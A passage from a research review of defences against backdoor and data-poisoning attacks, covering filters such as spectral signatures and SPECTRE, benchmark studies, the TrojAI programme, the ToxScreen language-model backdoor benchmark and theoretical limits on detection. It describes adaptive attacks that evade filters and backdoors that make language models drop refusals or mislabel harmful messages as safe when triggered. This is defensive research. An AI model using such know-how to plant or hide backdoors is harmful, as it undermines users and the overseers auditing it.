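Here I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the direction of largest variance, which is the score used in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 so that the score still works if the poison is spread over several directions.

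SPECTRE uses the assumed poisoning rate in its robust estimator and to set how many examples it removes, which is again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples. But it removes them only from the class with the highest average score, so it discards fewer good examples when the assumed rate is wrong.

The table gives the percentage attack success rate after applying each filter and retraining the model. Hayase and colleagues gave activation clustering extra help by specifying which of its two groups to remove examples from.

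| Trigger | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| Faint stripes over the image | 500 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 0.4 |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made things worse, because they removed clean images and left the poison. The three-pixel row breaks a different assumption, that the poisoned images share a single direction. With 250 images, spectral signatures also did much worse than Tran and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the two teams used different pairs of classes.

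The guarantee for SPECTRE's estimator assumes that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution. When Qi and colleagues ran SPECTRE on traffic signs, where some classes are much smaller than others, it removed all the poisoned examples from a BadNets attack but none from three other existing attacks. These all-or-nothing results suggest that it sometimes cleaned the wrong class.

### Examples that the network learns first

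Other methods rely on differences in how the network learns poisoned and clean examples. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data poisoned by nine different attacks, and in all nine the loss fell faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones. They argue that an attacker can hardly avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned examples or work less often.

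Clean examples also reach a low loss eventually, so their method widens the gap. For the first 20 passes through the data, it minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on an example and γ is 0.5. When the loss on an example drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes it up again. Clean examples hover around γ, while the network learns the poisoned ones so quickly that they fall below it anyway. The method then isolates the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest loss. For BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent poison, all the isolated examples were poisoned, compared with 26 per cent without this step.

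This leaves nine tenths of the poison in the dataset, and training a new network on the remaining data still gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent. The method therefore continues with the network it has and finally minimises

average loss on the other examples − average loss on the isolated examples

so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent. Average clean accuracy was 84.8 per cent, slightly better than without the defence but about four points below a network trained on clean data.

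Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, start from a different property: learning that a truck with a grey pixel is a deer does not help anyone recognise ordinary trucks or deer. Let e(S | T) be the expected error on a set S after training on a random fraction of S and T together, and e(S) the same without T. They call T incompatible with S if

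e(S) ≤ e(S | T)

so adding T brings no improvement on S. They assume that this holds between clean and poisoned data in both directions and for all their subsets. Under this assumption they prove that the smallest set with the lowest error on itself is either entirely clean or entirely poisoned.

Finding that set exactly would take too long, so the defender approximates it with inverse self-paced learning. The defender trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats with a smaller and smaller selection. The defender then sets the final selection aside and starts again on the rest, until the whole dataset is divided into groups. Next, the defender trains a separate model on each group, and each model votes for every group on which it gets more than half of the labels right. Votes are weighted by group size, and the defender keeps a group if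 it receives more than half of the total weighted vote.

The defence kept the attack success rate below 1 per cent in 134 of 165 tests. On the standard attack, which makes the model label one class as another, it succeeded in 22 of 24 tests. The best of three older filters, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded in 5.

Incompatibility is also an assumption about what the attacker wants to teach the model. In the capital-city data, the user's guess is sometimes right, so some poisoned examples contain correct facts. Training on these examples could well improve the model's answers to ordinary questions.

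### Very few poisoned examples

Spectral signatures can miss a small number of poisoned examples, because the variance they add is roughly proportional to their share of the class and is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A weak trigger makes them even harder to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean examples do not separate well.

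Anti-backdoor learning has a similar problem with rare triggers, because the network sees them less often and learns them more slowly. It still worked when Li and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 500 images. But the method always isolates 1 per cent of the training set, so when Qi and colleagues poisoned only 150 images, at most 30 per cent of the 500 isolated images could have been poisoned. The actual share was 4.2 per cent (21 images) for BadNets and 0.4 per cent (2 images) for an attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image. The last stage would then train the network to misclassify hundreds of clean images. Isolating a fixed 1 per cent therefore relies on a hidden assumption about the poisoning rate.

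Attackers do not need high poisoning rates. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies spectral signatures to models of program code, reports an attack success rate of 100 per cent for every attack tested, even when only 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

### Very many poisoned examples

Activation clustering discards the smaller group, which is the clean one if more than half of the class is poisoned. Spectral signatures also fail past this point, because they give higher scores to examples farther from the class average, which lies closer to the larger group. Along the line between the two groups' averages, clean examples are at an average distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the class average and poisoned ones at (1 − ε)‖Δ‖, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The clean examples therefore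 score higher once ε exceeds one half.

These defences depend on the poisoned share of the target class, which can be much larger than the poisoned share of the dataset. An attacker who relabels 5,000 images from the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 as the target class has poisoned 10 per cent of the dataset, but half of the images now in that class.

Inverse self-paced learning uses a vote that assumes most of the whole dataset is clean, but the defence became less reliable well before half the data was poisoned. It succeeded in 50 of 55 tests when Jin and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of a class and in 36 of 55 when they poisoned 20 per cent.

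Anti-backdoor learning does not need most of the data to be clean, and it kept working at higher poisoning rates. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Li and colleagues still reduced the success rates of four attacks to between 5 and 27 per cent. With 70 per cent poisoned, BadNets stayed at 5 per cent, but two attacks with more complicated triggers still worked 62 and 69 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 1 per cent of examples that the method isolates has to counteract almost 70 times as many poisoned ones. Li and colleagues argue that nobody should train on such a dataset anyway.

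### Correct labels

A clean-label attack removes much of the reason to expect separate clusters. The poisoned images in the "deer" class actually show deer, so the network can classify them partly by their ordinary features, and their representations may lie among those of other deer. Even if they did form a cluster, Chen and colleagues' retraining test would be likely to pass it, since a new model would recognise the deer.

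*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. The filter was given the class to search and allowed to remove enough images to catch all the poisoned ones, but for most pairs of classes it caught none. In another clean-label attack, with 125 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues found that spectral signatures caught 1, activation clustering caught 17 and SPECTRE caught all 125. Correct labels can therefore make the separation between poisoned and clean images too weak for the simpler methods to detect, though they do not always remove it.

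The methods based on training did better. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the data with two clean-label attacks, anti-backdoor learning cut the attacks' success rates from 62 and 54 per cent to almost zero. Jin and colleagues' method succeeded in 41 of 45 clean-label tests. One likely reason is that these attacks distort the picture so that the trigger is still the easiest thing to learn. A clean-label attack that doesn't do this could be harder to catch. Li and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly with one called feature collision, though their method still stopped the attack.

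Jin and colleagues' defence succeeded even though their assumption did not fully hold. As they expected, the clean-label poison lowered overall accuracy on clean images, but it raised accuracy on clean images of the class that contained the poison. This appears to conflict with the strict definition, which covers every subset, so the defence can evidently tolerate some violation of that definition.

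### A direct test of latent separability

Low poisoning rates and correct labels make the clusters harder to find, but the clusters may still exist. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who knows the defence, but controls only part of the training data and none of the training, can suppress them. They compared two adaptive attacks with six existing ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled images each time, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows the percentage of these images that each filter removed.

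| Filter | Six existing attacks | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 to 98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 to 100 | 6.9 | 0 |

After SPECTRE filtered the training data and the model was retrained, the existing attacks worked at most 7.7 per cent of the time, but the adaptive ones worked 69.0 and 94.8 per cent of the time. Without a filter, the adaptive attacks worked 76.5 and 97.5 per cent of the time, so SPECTRE did very little to stop them.

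These defences assume that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form distinct groups, and this assumption failed for the adaptive attacks. Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to calculate the silhouette score, which measures how well the two groups separate. It was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the existing attacks and about 0.1 for the adaptive ones. Better statistics, such as those SPECTRE uses, can reveal a weak separation, but they can't detect poisoned examples if there is no separation.

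The adaptive attacks altered more images in total, 300 and 450, because some of the altered images kept their correct labels. The larger totals do not explain the result, since SPECTRE still removed nearly all the poison when the existing attacks altered 300 images.

A simple linear classifier could still partly separate the two groups when given the true labels, and the attacks became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled images approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only data can remove the difference between the groups completely. Defences with other assumptions may also help. Neural Cleanse cut the second attack's success rate to 2.2 per cent, though it left the first attack's at 72.4 per cent.

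### Filters that need no assumed rate

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared twelve earlier methods in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* and found that each needed clean samples, a manually set threshold, or both. Three needed only the clean samples. The 2026 method based on decoy shortcuts relies on control of the training run instead of clean samples. Another approach assumes only that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

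Pal and colleagues' own filter builds on a 2023 observation by Guo and colleagues. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by 2, 3 and so on up to 12 usually changes the prediction if the image is clean, while a triggered image tends to stay in the target class. The share of these factors that leave the prediction unchanged can serve as a score.

This simple score has two weaknesses. Pixel values have a maximum, so a bright trigger can vanish into an equally bright background, and a dark object in a clean image may remain recognisable at every factor. Pal and colleagues therefore look for a mask m that covers the effective part of the trigger, and darken the image slightly by τ before scaling it. For each factor n, they compare the model's prediction for the original image x with its prediction for

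n · (x − τ) · m

and count +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. The average should be positive for poisoned images and negative for clean ones.

The filter searches for the mask and the poisoned images together. It looks for the mask that gives the suspected images the highest scores, and for the division of the dataset that leaves the lowest scores among the images treated as clean. Since the scores change sign between the two groups, the filter can use zero as the boundary, and the defender does not have to supply the poisoning rate. Pal and colleagues report an average AUROC about 4 to 36 per cent better than that of existing filters.

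In exchange, the filter assumes that the trigger still works after scaling, much as STRIP assumes that a trigger survives blending. Faint triggers are again difficult. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, a blended trigger had almost disappeared at a scaling factor of 7. The filter also fits one mask to all the suspected images, which should work best if the trigger appears in the same place each time. It therefore depends on the form of the trigger instead of the number of poisoned examples, although latent separability was meant to make the trigger's form irrelevant.

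## How well do defences hold up when the attack changes?

Researchers have tested most defences on one kind of trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 70 defences for image classifiers and records which attacks each was tested against. It divides triggers into three kinds: patches; functional triggers, which change the whole image slightly or differ from image to image; and semantic triggers, which here include physical objects such as sunglasses and features such as a smile.

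The survey's table lists around fifty defences that had been tested against patch triggers and eleven that had been tested against semantic triggers. Two of the eleven appear twice, so there may be only nine. Only about one defence in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger, and just one of those checks inputs at run time.

Cinà and colleagues also list three adaptive attacks on backdoor defences. All three defeat Neural Cleanse, two defeat activation clustering, and only four other defences appear in the list. Most defences not on the list had probably never been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

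These counts are from 2022 and describe what researchers had tried. A defence built for patches might turn out to work on sunglasses too if tested. Finding out how defences perform against unfamiliar attacks requires running many defences under the same conditions, as Abad and colleagues did for their 2025 review.

### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Researchers typically tested a defence on three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. They tested more than 73 per cent of the defences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and about 20 per cent on ImageNet. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73 per cent used only the two easy datasets, but that is hard to reconcile with three datasets being typical. The most common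 test attacks were BadNets and one that blends a picture over the image, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier.

Abad and colleagues contradict themselves about adaptive attackers. They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test against one, but by their own count about 58 per cent of the papers consider one. The share is 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. The count is probably more reliable than the claim in the introduction, though it does not measure how strong these attackers were.

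### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran about 15 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments. They used MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained three convolutional networks, the usual design for images, and one vision transformer, a newer design related to language models. They set the poisoning rate at 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 per cent, and also ran each defence with no poison.

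The five attacks were BadNets, the blended picture, a slight warp of the image, a fixed noise pattern computed to fool the network (AdvDoor) and a clean-label attack called Narcissus. AdvDoor and Narcissus had almost no effect on MNIST or ImageNet even without a defence, so results on those two datasets mostly concern the other three attacks.

PDB plants a defensive backdoor during training, and neural attention distillation (NAD) tries to erase a backdoor from a finished model. On MNIST, both reduced the attack success rate to roughly 10 to 18 per cent and kept clean accuracy above 90 per cent. They were also among the best methods on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1 per cent, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB did not finish within ten hours.

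The table shows averages over the attacks and networks, in per cent. The accuracy columns give the range across the four poisoning rates. Without any attack or defence, the networks averaged about 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69 per cent on ImageNet.

| Defence | Attack success on CIFAR-100, 0.5% poison | Attack success on CIFAR-100, 20% poison | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy on ImageNet |
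|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 34.3 | 20.7 | 60.5 to 64.8 | no result |
| NAD | 32.0 | 25.0 | 61.8 to 65.1 | 0.1 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 17.5 | 48.4 to 55.2 | 12.4 to 14.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 95.3 | 46.5 to 57.9 | 14.0 to 16.0 |
| Jin and colleagues' clustering | 55.9 | 95.1 | 63.9 to 69.2 | no result |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 68.3 | 9.1 to 12.6 | 70.8 to 71.1 |

Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. Its networks were as accurate on clean data as an undefended network, and the average attack success rate was at most 1.4 per cent at every poisoning rate. But on CIFAR-100, a smaller and easier dataset, its networks were correct only about one time in eight.

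The attack success rate means little once a defence has ruined the network. For NAD on ImageNet, the rate was about 50 per cent even when the training data contained no poison. A network that assigns every image to the same class will score 100 per cent if that class is the attacker's target and 0 otherwise, and an average of such scores could easily be 50.

Abad and colleagues used the default settings of every defence and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. A defender who saw clean accuracy fall to 0.1 per cent would try other settings. But they couldn't tune the settings to lower the attack success rate, because measuring it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The networks with ruined accuracy therefore show that a defence needs retuning for new data, but a defender would never notice a high attack success rate if accuracy stayed normal.

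How well a defence worked also depended on the network. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the attack success rate to about 7 per cent in one convolutional network, but the rate was still about 51 per cent in a vision transformer.

### Other triggers and poisoning rates

On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the success rate of attacks that add a simple pattern to 1 per cent or less and kept clean accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent. The Narcissus attack was much harder to stop. Metasift and one other method blocked it but also reduced clean accuracy to below 10 per cent. Trap and Replace gave the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22 per cent and a clean accuracy of about 53 per cent.

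PDB and NAD seem to improve at higher poisoning rates, probably because the averages at those rates leave out Narcissus, the hardest attack. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so an attacker who wants one target class can poison at most that class, which is 1 per cent of CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues therefore could not include it at 5 and 20 per cent.

As the poisoning rate rose, attack success against the spectral signatures filter increased from 41.4 to 95.3 per cent. The review does not give the success rate without a defence at each level, so part of the increase may reflect stronger attacks. The filter also requires poisoned images to be a minority in their class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and poisoning 1 per cent of the dataset adds another 500 to the target class, so only the lowest of the four rates clearly meets this condition.

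On ImageNet, even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5 per cent, violates this assumption. The dataset has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, so 0.5 per cent of the data is about five times the size of a single class. The same rate can therefore test different assumptions on different datasets.

More surprisingly, Jin and colleagues' clustering missed BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, which still worked 93.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100. In their own tests, the defence had nearly always stopped the standard attack. The new tests changed the dataset, the networks and the poisoning rates together, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

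Abad and colleagues also ran three detectors that inspect finished models, including Neural Cleanse and UNICORN, on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several kinds of network but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. This fits the earlier results for triggers that vary with the image.

Results also varied between runs of the same attack. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the collapses of NAD on ImageNet and Metasift on CIFAR-100 are much too large to be noise.

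### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, was the largest organised effort to build detectors. It focused on checking finished models for backdoors, since organisations often obtain these models from others. According to IARPA, the programme ran a series of challenge rounds, each with a public leaderboard and datasets built for a particular application. The rounds covered image and text models, agents trained by trial and error, and models used in computer security.

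*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that detectors transfer poorly between domains. A method that works on images often fails on text. The teams could usually reuse the basic idea, but adapting it took a lot of work each time.

Two main kinds of detector emerged in the competition. Detectors that analyse weights are fast and did best on small models when there were reference models for comparison, but they became much less effective on large ones. Detectors that search for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, need far more computation but were arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

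They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible because the number of possible inputs is vast and triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. This seems right for triggers of that kind but is too strong for fixed phrases, given Bullwinkel and colleagues' success in detecting backdoored language models.

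### Good scores on a benchmark, poor scores outside it

One round of TrojAI shows how much a detector's score can depend on the way a benchmark's builders trained its models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on 140 models from that round, all of which classify text as positive or negative. Two of the detectors search for a trigger, and the third is a meta-classifier, a model trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. The detectors caught between 69 and 81 per cent of the backdoored models and passed between 83 and 100 per cent of the clean ones.

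Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models on film reviews and on hate speech, using a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. PICCOLO, one of the search methods, had caught 81 per cent of the backdoors on the benchmark but found almost none in the film-review models, even though the team had trained these with ordinary settings and had not tried to hide the backdoors. Single-word triggers were generally easier to detect than the other two kinds.

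Next, they kept the triggers the same but changed how intensely the models trained on the poisoned examples. Detection became harder than at the usual intensity in 12 of the 18 combinations of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. In one case on hate speech, the meta-classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero. It had learned to recognise backdoors from models trained with typical settings, and these models looked different from those.

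Yan and colleagues' result repeats, on a larger scale, what Veldanda and Garg found when they retrained the sunglasses backdoor and what Khilar found when a lower learning rate caused false alarms. All three results come from small models, and Yan and colleagues used only one model. Still, all three show that a detector can depend on training details unrelated to the trigger.

### ToxScreen: recovering triggers from language models

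The 2026 benchmark *ToxScreen* covers more kinds of backdoor in larger models. It contains about 800 backdoored language models, built from six open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The trigger is a single token ("pls"), a phrase, a group of related names, a writing style or the mention of a certain person. When the trigger appears, the model stops refusing harmful requests, labels harmful messages as safe, takes a negative tone, or becomes negative about that person. The defender knows which of these behaviours to look for but has only the model to work with.

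The simplest defence tested is a token look-up. It adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts, which requires about 3.6 million model responses, and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use gradients to search for a prompt never recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor.

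The look-up had an advantage because the researchers had put the planted trigger in its list of candidates. The advantage is modest for a single token, since a real defender could scan the whole vocabulary with more work. It is decisive for a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", because there are far too many possible phrases to list. A writing style could not be put in such a list, because it isn't a token.

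Ranking the trigger first is also not always informative. In one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger hardly stood out. In another model, whose planted behaviour was to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how each token affects the weights responsible for a behaviour. Let B be a number for how strongly the model tends to refuse, θ the weights in its last few layers and x the input. The mixed second derivative

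M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong this connection is. For a candidate token c, they then compute

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A low ratio means that the token weakens the connection, as expected if a backdoor bypasses the usual refusal mechanism. Nearly all planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, and most of the jailbreak tokens had a ratio above 0.80. In their post on the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues report that two gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger, while a search based on this idea recovered it 42 per cent of the time. This search still has to work through a list of candidates, so it does not solve the problem of long phrases.

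Some backdoors had side effects that might lead a defender to suspect a model without finding its trigger. In one model, the researchers used various names for Joe Biden as the trigger, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor up to 97 per cent of the time. Many models also became unusually easy to jailbreak, and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points.

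*ToxScreen* also tests pruning, which assumes that the backdoor has parts of the network to itself. The researchers conclude that whether this holds depends on what the attacker planted. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the success rate of the backdoor that stops refusals from 21 to about 10 per cent. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. The same kind of pruning cut the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor from 46 to about 26 per cent, with about the same loss of general knowledge, so the difference between the two backdoors was small at this level. With 90 per cent of the heads removed, however, the negative-tone backdoor still worked between 61 and 81 per cent of the time in models whose knowledge had dropped to the level of guessing.

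### Are the test backdoors realistic?

Hughes and colleagues doubt that backdoors like their own represent the real threat. Researchers usually plant them by fine-tuning with little compute, which damages the model in ways an ordinary audit would notice, so nobody would deploy it. Researchers also tend to use one fixed phrase to trigger one specific behaviour. A capable model could instead react to its situation, such as signs of who is using it and why, and no short string of tokens would describe that trigger.

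If this is right, success on current benchmarks is only weak evidence that a defence will stop more careful attacks. Hughes and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, because a defence that can't handle simple backdoors probably won't handle sophisticated ones. Abad and colleagues warn against the related assumption that a defence which passes hard tests will also pass easy ones, citing the clustering method that missed BadNets. Their example is weak because the warping attack, which is supposed to be harder, worked less than half the time on CIFAR-100 even without a defence. Metasift's failure on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that difficulty doesn't follow a single scale. A defence that fails on a simple backdoor has a definite weakness, but that weakness may not matter against a different attack.

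### Why research produced specialised defences

One explanation is the amount of computing these experiments need. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing, and the whole study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet runs failed because they needed over 300 gigabytes of memory. Experiments on CIFAR-10 need little computing, and their results are easy to compare with earlier work.

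Cost explains the choice of datasets better than the choice of triggers. Testing a second trigger on CIFAR-10 adds little expense, yet by 2022 few researchers had done so. Habit is probably a stronger influence on the choice of triggers. Researchers usually compare a new defence with five or six older ones. STRIP and fine-pruning are among the three most popular choices, and the newest of the top five is anti-backdoor learning, from 2021. The natural way to show that a new defence beats an old one is to use the attacks the old one was tested on, so researchers keep reusing the same tests. Abad and colleagues also blame the pressure to publish quickly.

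Benchmarks pass on assumptions in the same way. Yan and colleagues note that benchmark builders choose training settings that make backdoors effective and quick to train. An attacker trains the model only once and would accept slower training or a slightly weaker backdoor if that made the backdoor harder to detect. Detectors are therefore developed on benchmarks that leave out the backdoors such an attacker would prefer. Nobody has tested these explanations directly, but they fit what researchers measured and what they left out.

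It can also be sensible to specialise. Abad and colleagues argue that in industry a defence tailored to one application is often more reliable than a very general one, and they recommend combining both kinds. They give no measurements to back this up, but TrojAI's experience of moving detectors between domains provides some support.

Specialising a defence is easiest to justify for the things that the defender controls. A company that checks faces at a door knows what kind of images it will receive and which network it uses, so it loses nothing by choosing a defence that works only for those images and that network. But the attacker chooses the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and a defence designed for particular choices works only if the attacker makes them. Sometimes the application limits the attacker as well. If every image comes from the company's own camera, an attacker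 at the door can't add faint noise to individual pixels and has to use something physical, such as glasses or a facial expression. A defence for that door could reasonably ignore invisible noise, but it would have to work on semantic triggers like these, which Cinà and colleagues found researchers had rarely tested.

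## Can any detector work against every backdoor?

A universal detector would find every backdoor without knowing how the attacker planted it. The detectors tested so far fall well short of this, but that may be partly because the benchmarks are narrow, which better research habits could fix. There are also three theoretical arguments that no universal detector can exist. They start from different premises, and a defender may have reason to reject some of those premises.

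### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE treat poisoned examples as outliers. They borrow this idea from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a distribution with a known structure, such as a Gaussian, and an adversary chooses the rest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) object that nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a detector has no standard for deciding which images are outliers.

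To illustrate the problem, researchers pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible. A model trained on these images was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat works as a trigger. But an honest photographer who dresses up cats could have supplied the same images. A detector that uses only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

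Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet model tends to classify a picture of something else as "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball appears in it. Deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on CIFAR-10.

The "Respond Spanish:" example raises the same difficulty for language models. Even the capital-city backdoor could be a legitimate feature. A developer might want the model to accept guesses after "Quartz ledger:" to record quiz answers, and that model's weights could be identical to the backdoored model's.

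Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, even if its designers never say so. For their own defence, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it applies only to a detector that has nothing but the data. A defender often knows more. Records of who supplied each image could distinguish the attacker from the photographer, and Khilar's auditor had a trusted base model and could use it to see what fine-tuning had added. The tennis ball example is also debatable. A picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain one, so the model's answer is not clearly wrong.

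### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* uses a stricter definition that avoids this objection. One fixed way of changing the input must make the model misclassify most images, while people still see the original class. Even by this standard, the researchers found 315 backdoors in 56 models that other people had trained normally, with at least one in every model.

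A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one ImageNet model assign 93.8 per cent of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch covered 0.9 per cent of the image, compared with 4.6 per cent for a patch that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model. Adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90 per cent of the test reviews in a model that classifies film reviews. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar natural backdoors in language models for program code.

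Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small trigger as a sign of tampering, but these models have such triggers without any tampering. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, and each one they found would be a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether the supplier is malicious. In the TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues raise the same concern about false alarms.

Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on what the defender wants. A company that wants to stop strangers from controlling its model should welcome it, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one. Retraining removed the natural backdoors in the study and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent. But a platform that wants to ban dishonest suppliers needs to know where the behaviour came from. It may not be able to tell from the behaviour alone, because the main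 cause of natural backdoors was the composition of the dataset, which is also what a data-poisoning attacker manipulates.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the question into a statistical test. A fair coin decides whether a training set of N examples is clean. If it is, every example comes from a distribution P. If not, each example comes from a backdoor distribution Q with probability γ and from P otherwise, so the data follow the mixture

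(1 − γ)·P + γ·Q

The detector has to determine how the coin landed, and its risk is the probability that it gets this wrong. Guessing has a risk of 0.5. The risk includes both false alarms and missed backdoors. Pichler and colleagues observe that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and do not report how often the defences flag clean ones.

A detector has error α if its risk is at most α for every permitted pair of P and Q. This requirement is what makes it universal. Pichler and colleagues define four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

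| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training set and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training set and the exact distribution P |
| Type 3 | The training set and both distributions, P and Q |

Type 0 is the usual situation of someone who has downloaded a model. In Type 2, the defender knows the exact probability of every possible clean example, which is far more than any real defender knows. If detection fails even in Type 2, it also fails in Types 0 and 1, however many clean examples the defender has.

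Detection is obviously impossible if P and Q are the same, so the theorem needs a measure of how far apart they are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no example can come from both. Even a Type 3 detector has a risk of at least

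½ − ½·γN·TV(P, Q)

so it can do little better than guess when the distance is tiny. Pichler and colleagues therefore permit only pairs with a distance of at least 1 − β. With β = 0.001, clean and poisoned examples come from almost entirely different distributions, which ought to make detection easy.

It does not. Let |X| be the number of possible examples, such as all possible images of a given size. Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 2 detector with error α needs at least

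N ≥ ½·log(2α) + √(¼·(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/(2α)))

training examples, using natural logarithms. When |X| is large, this is roughly √(β|X|·log(1/(2α))). If the number of possible examples is infinite, no finite training set is enough, and for every detector there are distributions on which it does no better than guessing. The poisoning rate γ does not appear in the bound, so the result holds even if the attacker has poisoned the whole dataset.

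### Why the bound resembles the birthday problem

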